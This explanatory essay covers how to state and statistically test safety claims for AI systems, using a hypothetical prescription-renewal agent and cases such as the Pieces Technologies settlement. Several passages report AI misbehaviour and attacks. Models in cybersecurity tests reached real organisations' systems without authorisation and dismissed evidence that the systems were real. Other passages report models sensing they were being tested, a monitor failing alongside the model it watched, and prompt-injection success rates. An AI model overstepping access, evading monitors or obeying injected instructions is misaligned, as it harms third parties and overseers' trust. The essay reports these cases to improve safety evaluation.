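- Per renewal issued, it is about 1 in 600, if the agent renews 600 of the requests and passes on or refuses the rest.
- Per dangerous request, it is 1 in 20.
- Per month, it is about one wrong renewal in a clinic that handles 1,000 requests a month.

A patient with several contraindications would probably care most about the third figure. The supplier can state any of the four figures in the claim, but should give enough information for a reader to work out the others.

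### The Pieces Technologies case

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas-area company, sold hospitals generative AI software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. In September 2024 the two sides announced an agreement, called an assurance of voluntary compliance (Fierce Healthcare, *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*).

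Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had reported its rate accurately. It also objected to Paxton's press release. According to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company said the agreement doesn't mention the safety of its products and carries no financial penalty. It said the dispute was only about how it reported hallucination rates under its own severity scale, which had taken several years to build. No industry-wide scale existed for hallucinations in summaries of hospital care.

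That last point is a fair defence of inventing a scale, but it makes publishing the scale more important. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%. The announcement didn't define "severe". The company's later figure, under the same label, is 100 times lower. The product may have improved a hundredfold, but the company could also have changed what it counted as severe or what it divided by, and a hospital had no way to tell.

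The later advertising also included a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%. Since 0.001% is 1 in 100,000, the two advertised rates are the same. "Critical" and "severe" may have been two names for one grade, or different grades with the same limit.

The number is exact, but a claim that uses it is still vague, because the vagueness has moved into the word "severe". Imagine that a hospital reviews 100,000 summaries and finds the following:

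| What the hospital counts | Number found | Compatible with "less than 1 per 100,000"? |
|---|---|---|
| Any statement the patient's record doesn't support | 400 | No |
| Unsupported statements that could change the patient's care | 150 | No |
| Unsupported statements that could cause serious injury | 20 | No |
| Unsupported statements that did cause serious injury | 0 | Yes |

All four rows describe the same invented summaries. If the hospital complained about the 150, the company could reply that it had meant the last row. To support even that row statistically, the company would need about 300,000 summaries with no such case.

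The unit matters just as much. In 2023 the chief executive of Pieces expected to reach less than one severe error per million summaries, which suggests that the company was counting per summary. If the later rate were per statement, and each summary contained 30 statements, it would allow one severe error in about 3,300 summaries. Rates per summary and per patient also differ. The first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or about 14 summaries each, so a severe error rate of 0.1% per summary could affect up to 1.4% of patients.

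Pieces compared its 2023 rate with studies in which as many as 10% of medical records contained serious factual errors. But a medical record may accumulate over years, while a summary covers a short period, and "serious factual errors" may not be the same as "severe hallucinations". The company also credited its rate partly to "human-in-the-loop supervision", so some of the accuracy may have come from people who corrected the drafts. A hospital that used the software without those people could expect more errors.

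Under the agreement, Pieces must either disclose what its advertised metrics mean or have them audited. It must also tell hospital staff how far they should rely on its products. The agreement lasts five years, though the state can end it after one. Disclosure is more useful to a hospital than an audit because the hospital can then check its own summaries against the definition. An auditor could confirm the company's arithmetic and still leave readers unsure what the company had counted. Smarter Technologies has since bought Pieces and used its technology in SmarterNotes, a new product, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*. The old rate wouldn't carry over to that product without new tests.

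Abridge, which also makes AI documentation software, has published a definition of its top severity grade, "major". An unsupported statement is major if most clinicians would agree that, left uncorrected, it would most likely make care worse or has a "non-trivial" chance of causing substantial harm. "Non-trivial" is open to interpretation, but a hospital could ask five clinicians to vote on a suspect statement. A weakness is that Abridge treats an error as less severe if readers would easily recognise it. How easily people spot an error is part of how well the review works, so a supplier that includes it in the severity grade may count the benefit of review twice.

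### Three ways to set the limit

The simplest limit is an absolute rate, such as 1 wrong renewal per 1,000 requests. The supplier needs to justify the number, and can do so by working backwards from what the clinic would accept. In a clinic with 10,000 requests a year, this limit allows ten wrong renewals. If one in ten of those is severe, the doctors must be willing to accept one severe error a year. If they aren't, the claim needs a separate, lower limit for severe errors. Without such a calculation, a number can look scientific even though nobody has derived it, as with the 1 in 10,000 in RobotCorp's trial safety case.

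The limit can also be current practice, so that the agent must do no worse than the staff who handled renewals before. This requires measuring how often the staff made mistakes and comparing like with like. Koopman and Widen call the equivalent standard for self-driving cars a positive risk balance, and describe how easily a company can meet it for the wrong reasons. A new automated car on empty city streets in fine weather will compare well with the average human driver, who has a 12-year-old car and sometimes drives in snow. In Pennsylvania, the fatality rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest.

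Koopman and Widen use the term "risk subsidy" for cases where a car's other safety features hide the poor performance of its computer driver. In their example, hypothetical automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than the average car, but only because they come with automatic emergency braking. A person driving the same car would be safer than the computer. Something similar may have happened with real cars. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Goodall in which early adopters of a driving feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than off, after adjustment, though they still did much better than the average US car.

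A clinic could make the same mistake if it installed the renewal agent and a new allergy filter on the same day. The filter might account for the whole improvement, and the staff might have done even better using the filter without the agent. To find out, the clinic would have to compare the agent with the staff when both use the filter.

People also disagree about how much safer than a human a system should be. Koopman and Widen cite a survey in which respondents found self-driving cars tolerable if they were four to five times as safe as a human driver, but broadly acceptable only if they were about a hundred times as safe. A RAND study popularised the idea that a 10% improvement is enough, because waiting for a larger one would lead to more deaths.

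British regulators generally require a third kind of limit, that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Applying it requires a list of the measures the supplier could take, with the cost and effect of each. For example, giving the agent access to kidney test results might prevent six wrong renewals a year for $3,000, or $500 each. Having a pharmacist recheck every order might prevent one more for another $70,000. Most people would call the first measure reasonable, and many would reject the second.

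This kind of limit can mislead because it contains no rate. A dangerous agent meets it if every further measure is expensive, and the supplier has an interest in making the measures look expensive. The supplier can make the claim testable by committing to a price, for example by stating that it has adopted every known measure that costs less than $5,000 per wrong renewal prevented. A critic could refute that by finding a known measure below that price that the supplier had not adopted.

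In the United States, the corresponding standard for cars is the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen find that regulators in both countries mostly ask whether the maker could have reduced a particular risk further, and pay less attention to the overall rate. Tesla, for example, recalled cars that rolled through stop signs, regardless of its average crash rate. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) argues that this standard is too low on its own, since it means only that a car isn't dangerous enough to recall. He compares it to requiring only that food be non-toxic when people want food that is edible.

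A supplier can combine several kinds of limit. For the renewal agent, it could set an absolute ceiling, require the agent to do no worse than the clinic's staff, and commit to adopting cheap improvements even when the agent is already below the ceiling.

### When a better average hides a worse risk for some

All three limits can hold on average while one group of patients is worse off. Take a chain of clinics with 100,000 requests a year, of which 10,000 come from patients with kidney disease. All the figures are invented:

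| | Wrong renewals by staff | Wrong renewals by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with kidney disease | 20 of 10,000 | 60 of 10,000 |
| Everyone else | 180 of 90,000 | 45 of 90,000 |
| Total | 200 of 100,000 | 105 of 100,000 |

The agent nearly halves the total but triples the risk for patients with kidney disease. Koopman and Widen object to net figures for this reason. In one of their hypothetical cases, automated cars halve road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They expect the public to reject this outcome, and want no net transfer of risk onto disadvantaged or vulnerable groups. A European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles goes further and recommends that no category of road user should face more risk than before.

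The clinics could pass all requests from kidney patients to a nurse and keep the agent's benefit for the other patients. Rejecting the agent entirely would spare 40 patients with kidney disease but leave 135 more errors among the others, so the clinics would lose the net reduction of 95 wrong renewals a year shown in the table. A strict rule against any transfer makes more sense when the maker can fix the problem or keep the affected group out of the system than when neither is possible and the total benefit is large.

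The rule also needs a fixed list of groups. If a supplier compares the agent with the staff in 20 separate groups and uses the usual 5% threshold for each, there is about a 64% chance that at least one group will appear worse off, even if the agent does as well as the staff in every group. The claim should therefore name a few groups in advance and set a limit for each. These should be groups that are vulnerable or that the agent could plausibly serve badly.

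Koopman and Widen also think that a good average shouldn't excuse an error no competent person would make. In their words, someone who saves a thousand lives doesn't get "a coupon for one free homicide". The renewal agent would make such an error if it renewed penicillin for a patient whose record begins with a penicillin allergy warning. Patients would probably find that harder to forgive than missing several obscure drug interactions, so the supplier could set a much lower limit for such obvious errors.

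### Describing each control

The limit applies to the agent with its controls in place, so the claim has to describe them well enough for someone to check. For each control, it should state which hazard the control reduces, who operates it, how much it can handle and how often it fails. For the renewal agent, with invented figures, the entries might be:

| Control | Hazard it reduces | Who operates it | How much it can handle | How often it fails |
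|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy filter | Renewals despite a recorded allergy, but no other contraindication | The supplier | Every renewal | Misses 2% of planted allergies |
| Nurse review | Any wrong renewal among the doubtful cases | The clinic | 60 requests a day | Misses 5% of planted errors |
| No permission to order controlled drugs | Orders for drugs such as morphine | The pharmacy's IT staff | Every order | No failures in 200 attempts |

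Suppliers often leave out the last column, although researchers can measure it. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* describes a test of an agent with an automated filter meant to stop made-up patient statements and measurements. The agent produced 728 hallucinations on simulated cases from one set of medical questions. The filter blocked 532 of them and let through 196, or 27%, and these affected the diagnosis in 70% of the cases.

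Two modified versions of the agent did better. The best produced 461 hallucinations, and the filter missed 94 (20%) of them. About half as many got through as before, because the agent made fewer errors and the filter caught a larger share. If a supplier reported only the final figure, a clinic couldn't tell whether the agent or the filter had improved, so it wouldn't know what would happen if the filter broke down.

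Human reviewers miss errors too. *For the record*, a review of research on AI documentation tools, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If those percentages are shares of notes with at least one such error, reviewers fixed about seven of every eight affected notes but left a significant error in about one in 13 of all notes. Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors from newer systems, because speech recognition tends to produce wrong words that often look odd on the page, while a language model's mistakes read smoothly. The paper adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, since the reader has to notice what is missing.

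Checking also takes time. In a simulation described in the same review, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, so a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing. If the nurse at the clinic can check 60 renewals a day and the agent passes on 90, the other 30 have to wait or go through unchecked. If they go through, more than a third of the errors get past this control, even though the nurse misses only 5% of the errors in the renewals she checks.

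Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran into both problems in 2026. Its automated monitors flag flawed tasks in the training of its models, and people decide what to do about each flag. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the flaws began to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them. Reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. This shows that such a review can fail, but the company gives no rate for these mistakes.

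### Why failure rates don't simply multiply

You can multiply the error rates of two controls in a row only if the second is no more likely to miss the first one's errors than the errors used to measure its miss rate. Suppose the agent makes an error in 1% of requests, and the clinic has measured that the reviewer misses 5% of errors. If the 5% also holds for the agent's errors, 0.05% of requests, or 5 in 10,000, end in a wrong renewal. At worst, the reviewer misses every error the agent makes, so all 100 wrong renewals get through and the rate is 1%, the same as with no reviewer.

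The truth is usually somewhere in between, and a clinic's estimate can be far off without the clinic noticing. Suppose the reviewer misses 2% of obvious errors but 60% of those where the contraindication appears only in a scanned hospital letter. The clinic tests the reviewer with 100 planted errors, of which 95 are obvious and five involve letters. The reviewer misses about five, so the clinic calculates a miss rate of 5%. But the agent also rarely misses obvious contraindications, so 80 of its 100 real errors involve letters. The reviewer misses about 48 of the 100, and the rate of wrong renewals is 0.48%, nearly ten times the 0.05% the clinic had calculated.

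Two controls tend to miss the same cases when they rely on the same information. For example, a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary of the record can't see what the summary leaves out. Giving the reviewer the record itself helps, as does planting errors that resemble the agent's real ones. The best evidence is a count of the wrong renewals that get past all the controls together, because it doesn't depend on assumptions about how the controls' failures are related.

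### A control that was missing

A control gives no protection if nobody has switched it on. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes tests of its models' hacking skills in which the main control was isolation from the internet. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access. But they did have it in some test environments built by an outside partner, because of a misunderstanding between the partner and Anthropic. Models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

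Neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth case, from January 2026, that the first review had missed. So for about six months, a statement that the tests were isolated would have been false, although everyone involved believed it.

The company had removed the safeguards that come with its public models to measure what the models could do without them, which made the isolation far more important. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". It first described the incidents as mainly an operational failure, but after further analysis it also blamed the models, which tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real.

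Controls used together can fail for the same reason. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed one incident because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that the systems were simulated. Since the model and the monitor would have made the same mistake, multiplying their failure rates would have greatly underestimated the chance of both failing.

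Anthropic now wants evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation and monitor each run live. It also asks them to word limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements about the environment, which may be false. A safety claim needs the same kind of check, and it should state when and how someone last confirmed that each control was working. At the clinic, a staff member could send a morphine order for a made-up patient from the agent's account each morning and check that the pharmacy's system rejects it.

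## How much testing a claim needs

One rejected morphine order is enough to show that the pharmacy's block was working that morning. A claim about a rate needs far more testing. Suppose the supplier runs the renewal agent on 100 requests and finds no wrong renewals. An agent that gets 1 request in 100 wrong would also make no errors in a test of that size about 37% of the time, so the result is little evidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000.

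### What a clean test supports

If the agent's true error rate is p, it gets a single request right with probability 1 − p, and it gets n independent requests right with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the error rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The usual convention is to rule out every rate at which a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the one at which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05, which gives:

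> upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is the highest true rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n once n exceeds about 30. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

| Independent tests, no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
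|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| About 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The 95% describes the method, not the chance that a particular agent meets its limit. An agent whose error rate is exactly at the limit would pass one in 20 such tests by luck.

A small test can be enough if the claim is modest. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, checked 20 components for false positives and found none. The researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate a false-positive rate of up to 20%, so an upper bound of 13.9% met their standard. They don't claim that their evaluator has no false positives, and they offer no guarantee for kinds of component they didn't test. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on networks, uses the rule of three to plan its tests. Its designers expect to need a few hundred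 runs in each condition to claim that an agent does damage in under 1% of runs.

Readers can also judge a clean result by how much it should change their minds. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two possible rates of harmful answers for a model, one half the other, on a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run, with no harmful answers, is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so a clean run would leave a reader about as unsure as before. Kaur audited eight test suites and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

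Kaur also argues that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single failure. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time should give about five in response to 520 prompts, so even a result with only one harmful answer is evidence for the lower rate.

### What each failure costs

An error doesn't sink the claim, but it raises the bound and so the number of tests the supplier needs:

| Failures found | Upper bound | Tests needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 |
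|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | About 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | About 6,290 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | About 7,750 |
| 6 | 11.8/n | About 11,840 |

For instance, two wrong renewals in 5,000 old requests don't support a claimed limit of 1 per 1,000. The observed rate is 0.4 per 1,000, but the upper bound is about 1.26 per 1,000.

The supplier should therefore plan a test that allows some errors. If the agent's true rate is 0.4 per 1,000, it has only a 30% chance of handling 2,995 requests without an error. For an 80% chance of passing, the supplier needs about 11,840 requests and a rule that allows up to six errors. A much better agent needs less testing. With a true rate of 0.05 per 1,000, it would pass the 2,995-request test 86% of the time.

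The supplier also has to choose the number of tests before starting. Suppose it plans 2,995 tests, extends to 4,740 if it finds one error, and extends again to 6,290 if it finds two. Each bound looks valid alone, but an agent exactly at the limit now has three chances to pass and does so about 9% of the time instead of 5%. Repairing the agent after each error and rerunning the same requests is worse, because the repaired agent is a new configuration and its makers have already seen the requests.

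### Why 3,000 runs may count as 545

All of these figures assume independent tests. The tests in many test sets aren't independent, because running one scenario ten times takes less work than writing ten scenarios. If the agent handles a patient with a penicillin allergy correctly once, it will probably do so again, so the second run adds little evidence.

Survey statisticians correct for this with a formula. With N runs in groups of m, and a correlation of ρ between runs in the same group, the test is worth roughly this many independent runs:

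> effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

A correlation of 0 means a repeat is as informative as a new scenario, and a correlation of 1 means all ten runs of a scenario always have the same result. If 300 scenarios are each run ten times, a correlation of 0.5 makes the 3,000 runs equivalent to 3,000 / 5.5, or about 545, independent runs. The upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.55%.

A test with no failures can't reveal the correlation, because every run had the same result. The supplier could estimate it from an earlier version that sometimes failed. Otherwise the cautious choice is to count each scenario once, which leaves 300 tests and a bound of 1%. Repeats are still useful for comparing designs. *ANI-Gamut* replays the same faults at each level of its benchmark to look for events that caused damage at one level and not at another.

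A reworded attack isn't necessarily a new test. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes a study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They used two automated tools to generate prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in the emails or web pages an agent reads. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers then retrained a small model on each collection and attacked both versions with methods neither had seen. At worst, the attacks hijacked the version trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other version in 11.

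The researchers think the tools kept reusing a few tricks in new words. Both tools had checks to force variety, but the checks measured differences in wording, and one tool could pass its check by changing capital letters. The test was small, at forty tasks, though the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. Similarly, testing the renewal agent on 50 patients with different names and the same penicillin allergy is close to testing one scenario.

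Errors in grading weaken the evidence too. The grader, whether a pharmacist or another AI model, will miss some wrong renewals. If the grader misses 20% of them, the recorded rate is 80% of the true rate, so a bound of 0.1% becomes 0.1 / 0.8, or 0.125%. To get back to 0.1%, the supplier needs about 3,744 clean tests instead of 2,995.

The 20% miss rate is also an estimate. If the grader missed 10 of 50 planted errors, the true miss rate could be as high as about 32%, and the bound would then be nearly 0.15%. Graders also raise false alarms, but these weaken the claim less, because a second person usually checks every case the grader flags. The cases it passes are rarely checked again, so the supplier should have pharmacists recheck a random sample of them.

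A result for everyone is also weak evidence about any one group. If 60 of the 3,000 requests came from patients with kidney disease and the agent handled all 60 correctly, the upper bound for those patients is 4.9%, or 49 times the limit of 1 in 1,000. To show that it meets the limit for them, the agent would have to handle 2,995 of their requests without a failure. The supplier can collect more requests from these patients and correct the overall rate afterwards, much as the IDx-DR investigators did with patients who had high blood sugar.

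These losses compound. A brochure might truthfully report "no failures in 3,000 tests", but if each scenario was run ten times, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs, and the grader missed a fifth of errors, those tests support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.7%.

### Whether the test measures the hazard

More tests don't help if they measure the wrong thing. A supplier could give the agent 3,000 exam questions about which drugs are dangerous for which patients, and a perfect score would show that the model's pharmacology is accurate. But the hazard is a wrong renewal, which the agent might still cause because it never opened the hospital letter that mentions the ulcer. Researchers use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

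Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed the construct validity of AI benchmarks. They started from 46,114 papers at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, most of them published between 2020 and 2024, and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then answered a common set of questions about each one. They found that:

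- 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness".
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 53.4% presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The last figure means that most of these benchmarks lacked even the arithmetic above. The reviewers' judgements were somewhat uncertain, because two people coding the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Most of the benchmarks measured abilities such as reasoning, and 8.1% were about alignment, so the percentages may not apply to companies' private safety tests.

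A reasonable-looking test can mislead. The review gives the example of the AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it wouldn't predict how the model does with large numbers. Old prescription requests could have a similar bias. If the clinic's receptionists used to phone patients about confusing messages before entering them in the system, the archive contains only the clear ones.

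*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two ways to check a test's validity that come from psychology. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same thing agree, and discriminant validity means that a measure can be told apart from measures of other things. For the renewal agent, versions that do well on the supplier's test should also do well when pharmacists audit real renewals. The score also shouldn't simply track how often the agent passes requests to the nurse, because an agent that passed her every request would make no wrong renewals but would be useless.

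The metric can be wrong even when the test cases are right. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* measured the size of a planted fault by how much of a component's definition it changed, but a measure based on traffic predicted the outcomes better. A supplier that plants faults in the agent's drug list could make the same mistake by counting missing lines. One missing line about a common blood thinner may matter more than 50 about drugs that nobody at the clinic takes.

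Kaur treats sample size, representative inputs and generalisation beyond the tested cases as separate requirements, and a larger sample meets only the first. For ordinary use, a random sample of recent requests is usually the best way to get representative inputs. Generalisation is harder to establish because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict, and it also relies on monitoring during training, outside testers and studies of the models' internal workings. The renewal agent's supplier could at least make its tests harder to recognise by avoiding patient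 names such as "Test Patient 14".

### Attackers who adapt

The bound of 3/n applies when the tests are a random sample of what the agent will face. An attacker doesn't send random requests. If one message in a million tricks the agent into ordering the wrong drug, ordinary patients may never send it, but an attacker who finds it once can send it to every clinic that uses the agent. A safety claim should therefore give separate figures for ordinary use and for attacks.

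A success rate from a fixed list of attacks is a poor guide to how a system will fare against an attacker who can change tactics. In a study described by Help Net Security, university researchers also trained agents with a defence they had developed. On a public set of everyday tasks, ready-made attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts. On a harder set of 40 tasks, attackers who rewrote their messages over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the tasks. Part of the gap comes from the choice of tasks, because the researchers picked those 40 after finding that simple attacks worked on them when the model had no protection.

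Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) is clearer because it reports attacks by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. It covers only prompt injection. The safeguards are probes that check whatever the model reads for injected instructions and, for browsing, a filter on the model's actions.

| Setting and attacker | Attempts | Success without these safeguards | Success with them |
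|---|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of task, fixed attacks from public contests | 1, then 15 | 0.1% after one attempt, 1.0% after 15 | Not reported |
| Coding, automated attacker trained on the test scenarios | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger version of that attacker | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
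| Operating a computer by its screen, automated attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Web browsing, attacks developed against an older model | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | None |

Someone quoting a single number for this model's resistance to attack could pick 0.1% or 57%. For coding alone, the fixed attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time after 15 attempts. Anthropic itself warns that fixed benchmarks can give a false sense of security.

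It also rightly points out that the automated attackers trained on the scenarios in the test and had 200 tries at each, whereas a real attacker knows the target less well and risks detection with every attempt. However, Gray Swan, the company that built these attackers, trained the weaker one against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged, so someone who could practise on Fable 5.1 itself might do better.

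Whether a claim counts attempts or scenarios matters as much as which attacker is used in the test. Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut successful attempts by more than three quarters but protected only two more scenarios, because an attacker with 200 tries needs just one success. The drop in successful attempts is the relevant figure for a customer whose system locks out a sender after three suspicious messages, while the number of scenarios protected is more relevant if the system allows unlimited tries.

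The successful attempts in the browsing results were also clustered. All 29 fell in ten scenarios, but they would have been spread over about 26 if the 1,100 attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed. Finding no successes with safeguards on should therefore count as closer to 110 tests than 1,100, which puts the upper bound at about 2.7% of scenarios like these. That bound applies to attacks that worked on an older model, and is weak evidence about new attacks.

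Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in coding and browsing exploited an interaction between controls. When a filter flags a request as possible hacking, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which turned out to be easier to hijack. In the test with the stronger attacker, the older model handled about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking, but these requests came from at most 40 scenarios, so they are far from 2,826 independent tests. The handover made no such difference on the fixed attacks, so a tester who used only those would have missed the problem.

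The table no longer describes Anthropic's best model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the successor on 9 November, and the September figures don't apply to it.

Before relying on a failed attack as evidence of safety, a supplier should check that the attack could have succeeded. Kaur illustrates this with two hypothetical attack methods. The first works 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one, so a single failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. The second works 90% of the time on both, so its failure is no evidence of safety. The supplier can roughly tell such attacks apart by running each one on the agent with its controls switched off. If an attack fails there too, its failure on the protected agent doesn't show that the controls work.

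### Limits too low to test directly

Pieces Technologies advertised a limit of 1 in 100,000 for severe hallucinations. Testing that limit directly needs about 300,000 cases with no severe hallucinations. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 10,000 hours, or roughly six years of one person's work. Kaur calculates that for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even a benchmark of 100,000 prompts with no failures can't double the odds in favour of the safer of two hypotheses, and thinks that claims about such harms should rest on evidence other than benchmarks.

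The supplier can sometimes run fewer tests by testing only the cases that can go wrong. If 20 in every 1,000 requests are for a contraindicated medicine, a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 requests overall is equivalent to 1 in 20 of these dangerous requests, and testing 59 of them without a failure is enough to support it. A limit of 1 in 100,000 requests overall takes about 5,990. The supplier must know how common dangerous requests are and find them without favouring the easy ones. If it searches the records for typed allergy entries, the test will leave out the contraindications in scanned letters, which the agent is most likely to miss.

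The supplier can also combine evidence on separate controls. Suppose the agent alone makes no errors in 299 requests, and a filter catches all of 299 planted errors. The agent's error rate and the filter's miss rate then each have an upper bound of 1%. Multiplying them gives a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the rate of uncaught errors from 598 tests, whereas testing that rate directly would take about 30,000. (Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in the product is at least 90%, not 95%.) But the filter, like human reviewers, may miss more of the agent's own errors than of planted ones. One control can also make another hazard worse, as happened with Anthropic's handover to an older model. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies similar calculations for agents that need several steps to complete a dangerous task. It cautions against presenting the results as unconditional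 safety claims, because they depend on assumptions that audits don't test and can change substantially if those assumptions change.

A third approach is to extrapolate from near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test request is to produce the bad behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did. The highest of these probabilities tends to rise as the number of requests grows, and the researchers project that trend to the scale of real use. In an invented example, the riskiest of 1,000 requests has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a wrong renewal, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the highest probability keeps rising tenfold with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of a million requests would have a 1 in 1,000 chance.

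The method can give a warning before anyone has seen a failure. But the trend might change beyond the range of the data, and the test requests must resemble the real ones. The researchers hope that past requests will represent future ones for many kinds of risk. They also point out that deliberately searching for bad behaviour can find cases too rare to matter, or miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. A supplier that rents its model may not have access to the output probabilities, and it can't measure a chance of 1 in 1,000,000 by running a request 100 times.

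Releasing the system in stages provides test cases from real use. The supplier could start with one clinic where a nurse checks every renewal, and add clinics as the evidence grows. At 10,000 requests a year per clinic, one clinic would need 30 years to produce 300,000 requests, while 200 clinics would need about eight weeks. Somebody still has to review every request, so the supplier avoids having to create test cases but not the labour of checking them. Staged release also exposes the first patients to a risk that nobody has yet bounded, which is hard to justify if a single error could kill. Because the nurse is a control, the only results that carry over if the supplier later removes her are the errors she recorded before correcting them.

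The supplier's last option is to claim less. It could claim a limit of 1 in 1,000 for wrong renewals in general, which it can test, and prevent the worst ones, such as an order for morphine, by blocking the agent's permission to make them. This is usually the most honest choice, but the clinic may need a lower limit. If its doctors can't accept ten wrong renewals a year, even a well-supported claim of 1 in 1,000 is a reason not to let the agent work alone. The supplier may also lose the sale to a rival that claims 1 in 100,000 after a few hundred tests. A clinic can guard against such claims by asking every supplier how many independent cases it tested, how many failed and who graded them.

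## Deciding what would falsify the claim and watching for it

The clinic should also ask what the supplier would have done if the test had gone badly. If nobody wrote that down beforehand, the supplier can nearly always find a reason not to count some of the failures.

### Writing the condition before the test

Suppose the supplier runs the renewal agent on 11,840 requests and needs six errors or fewer to support its limit of 1 in 1,000. The pharmacists find nine, but the team reviews them and excludes three: one patient was about to change clinics, one contraindication was in a barely legible letter, and one patient had two doctors who disagreed. Each exclusion is defensible, and the agent passes with the six errors that remain.

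But nobody searched the other 11,831 requests for departing patients and illegible letters. If the team can always excuse up to three errors, an agent exactly at the limit will pass about 26% of the time instead of 5%. The same exclusions would have done no harm if the supplier had applied them to every request before the agent processed any.

Before the test, the supplier should therefore write down:

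- what counts as an error, and which requests are out of scope
- how many errors will sink the claim
- who rules on disputed cases, without knowing the count so far
- what the supplier will do if the claim fails, and by when

Without the last item, a supplier can admit the failure and carry on, as AEYE Health did with its eye-screening software. The safety researcher Tim Kelly calls the result an "apologetic safety case", which concedes that something doesn't quite work as intended and then explains why that is all right. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recommends Kelly's list of such traps to the nuclear industry.

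Sometimes a test exposes a mistake in the condition itself, such as an error in the clinic's drug reference. The supplier should then report the result under the original rule, correct the rule and test again on new requests.

### Refuted, weakened or lapsed

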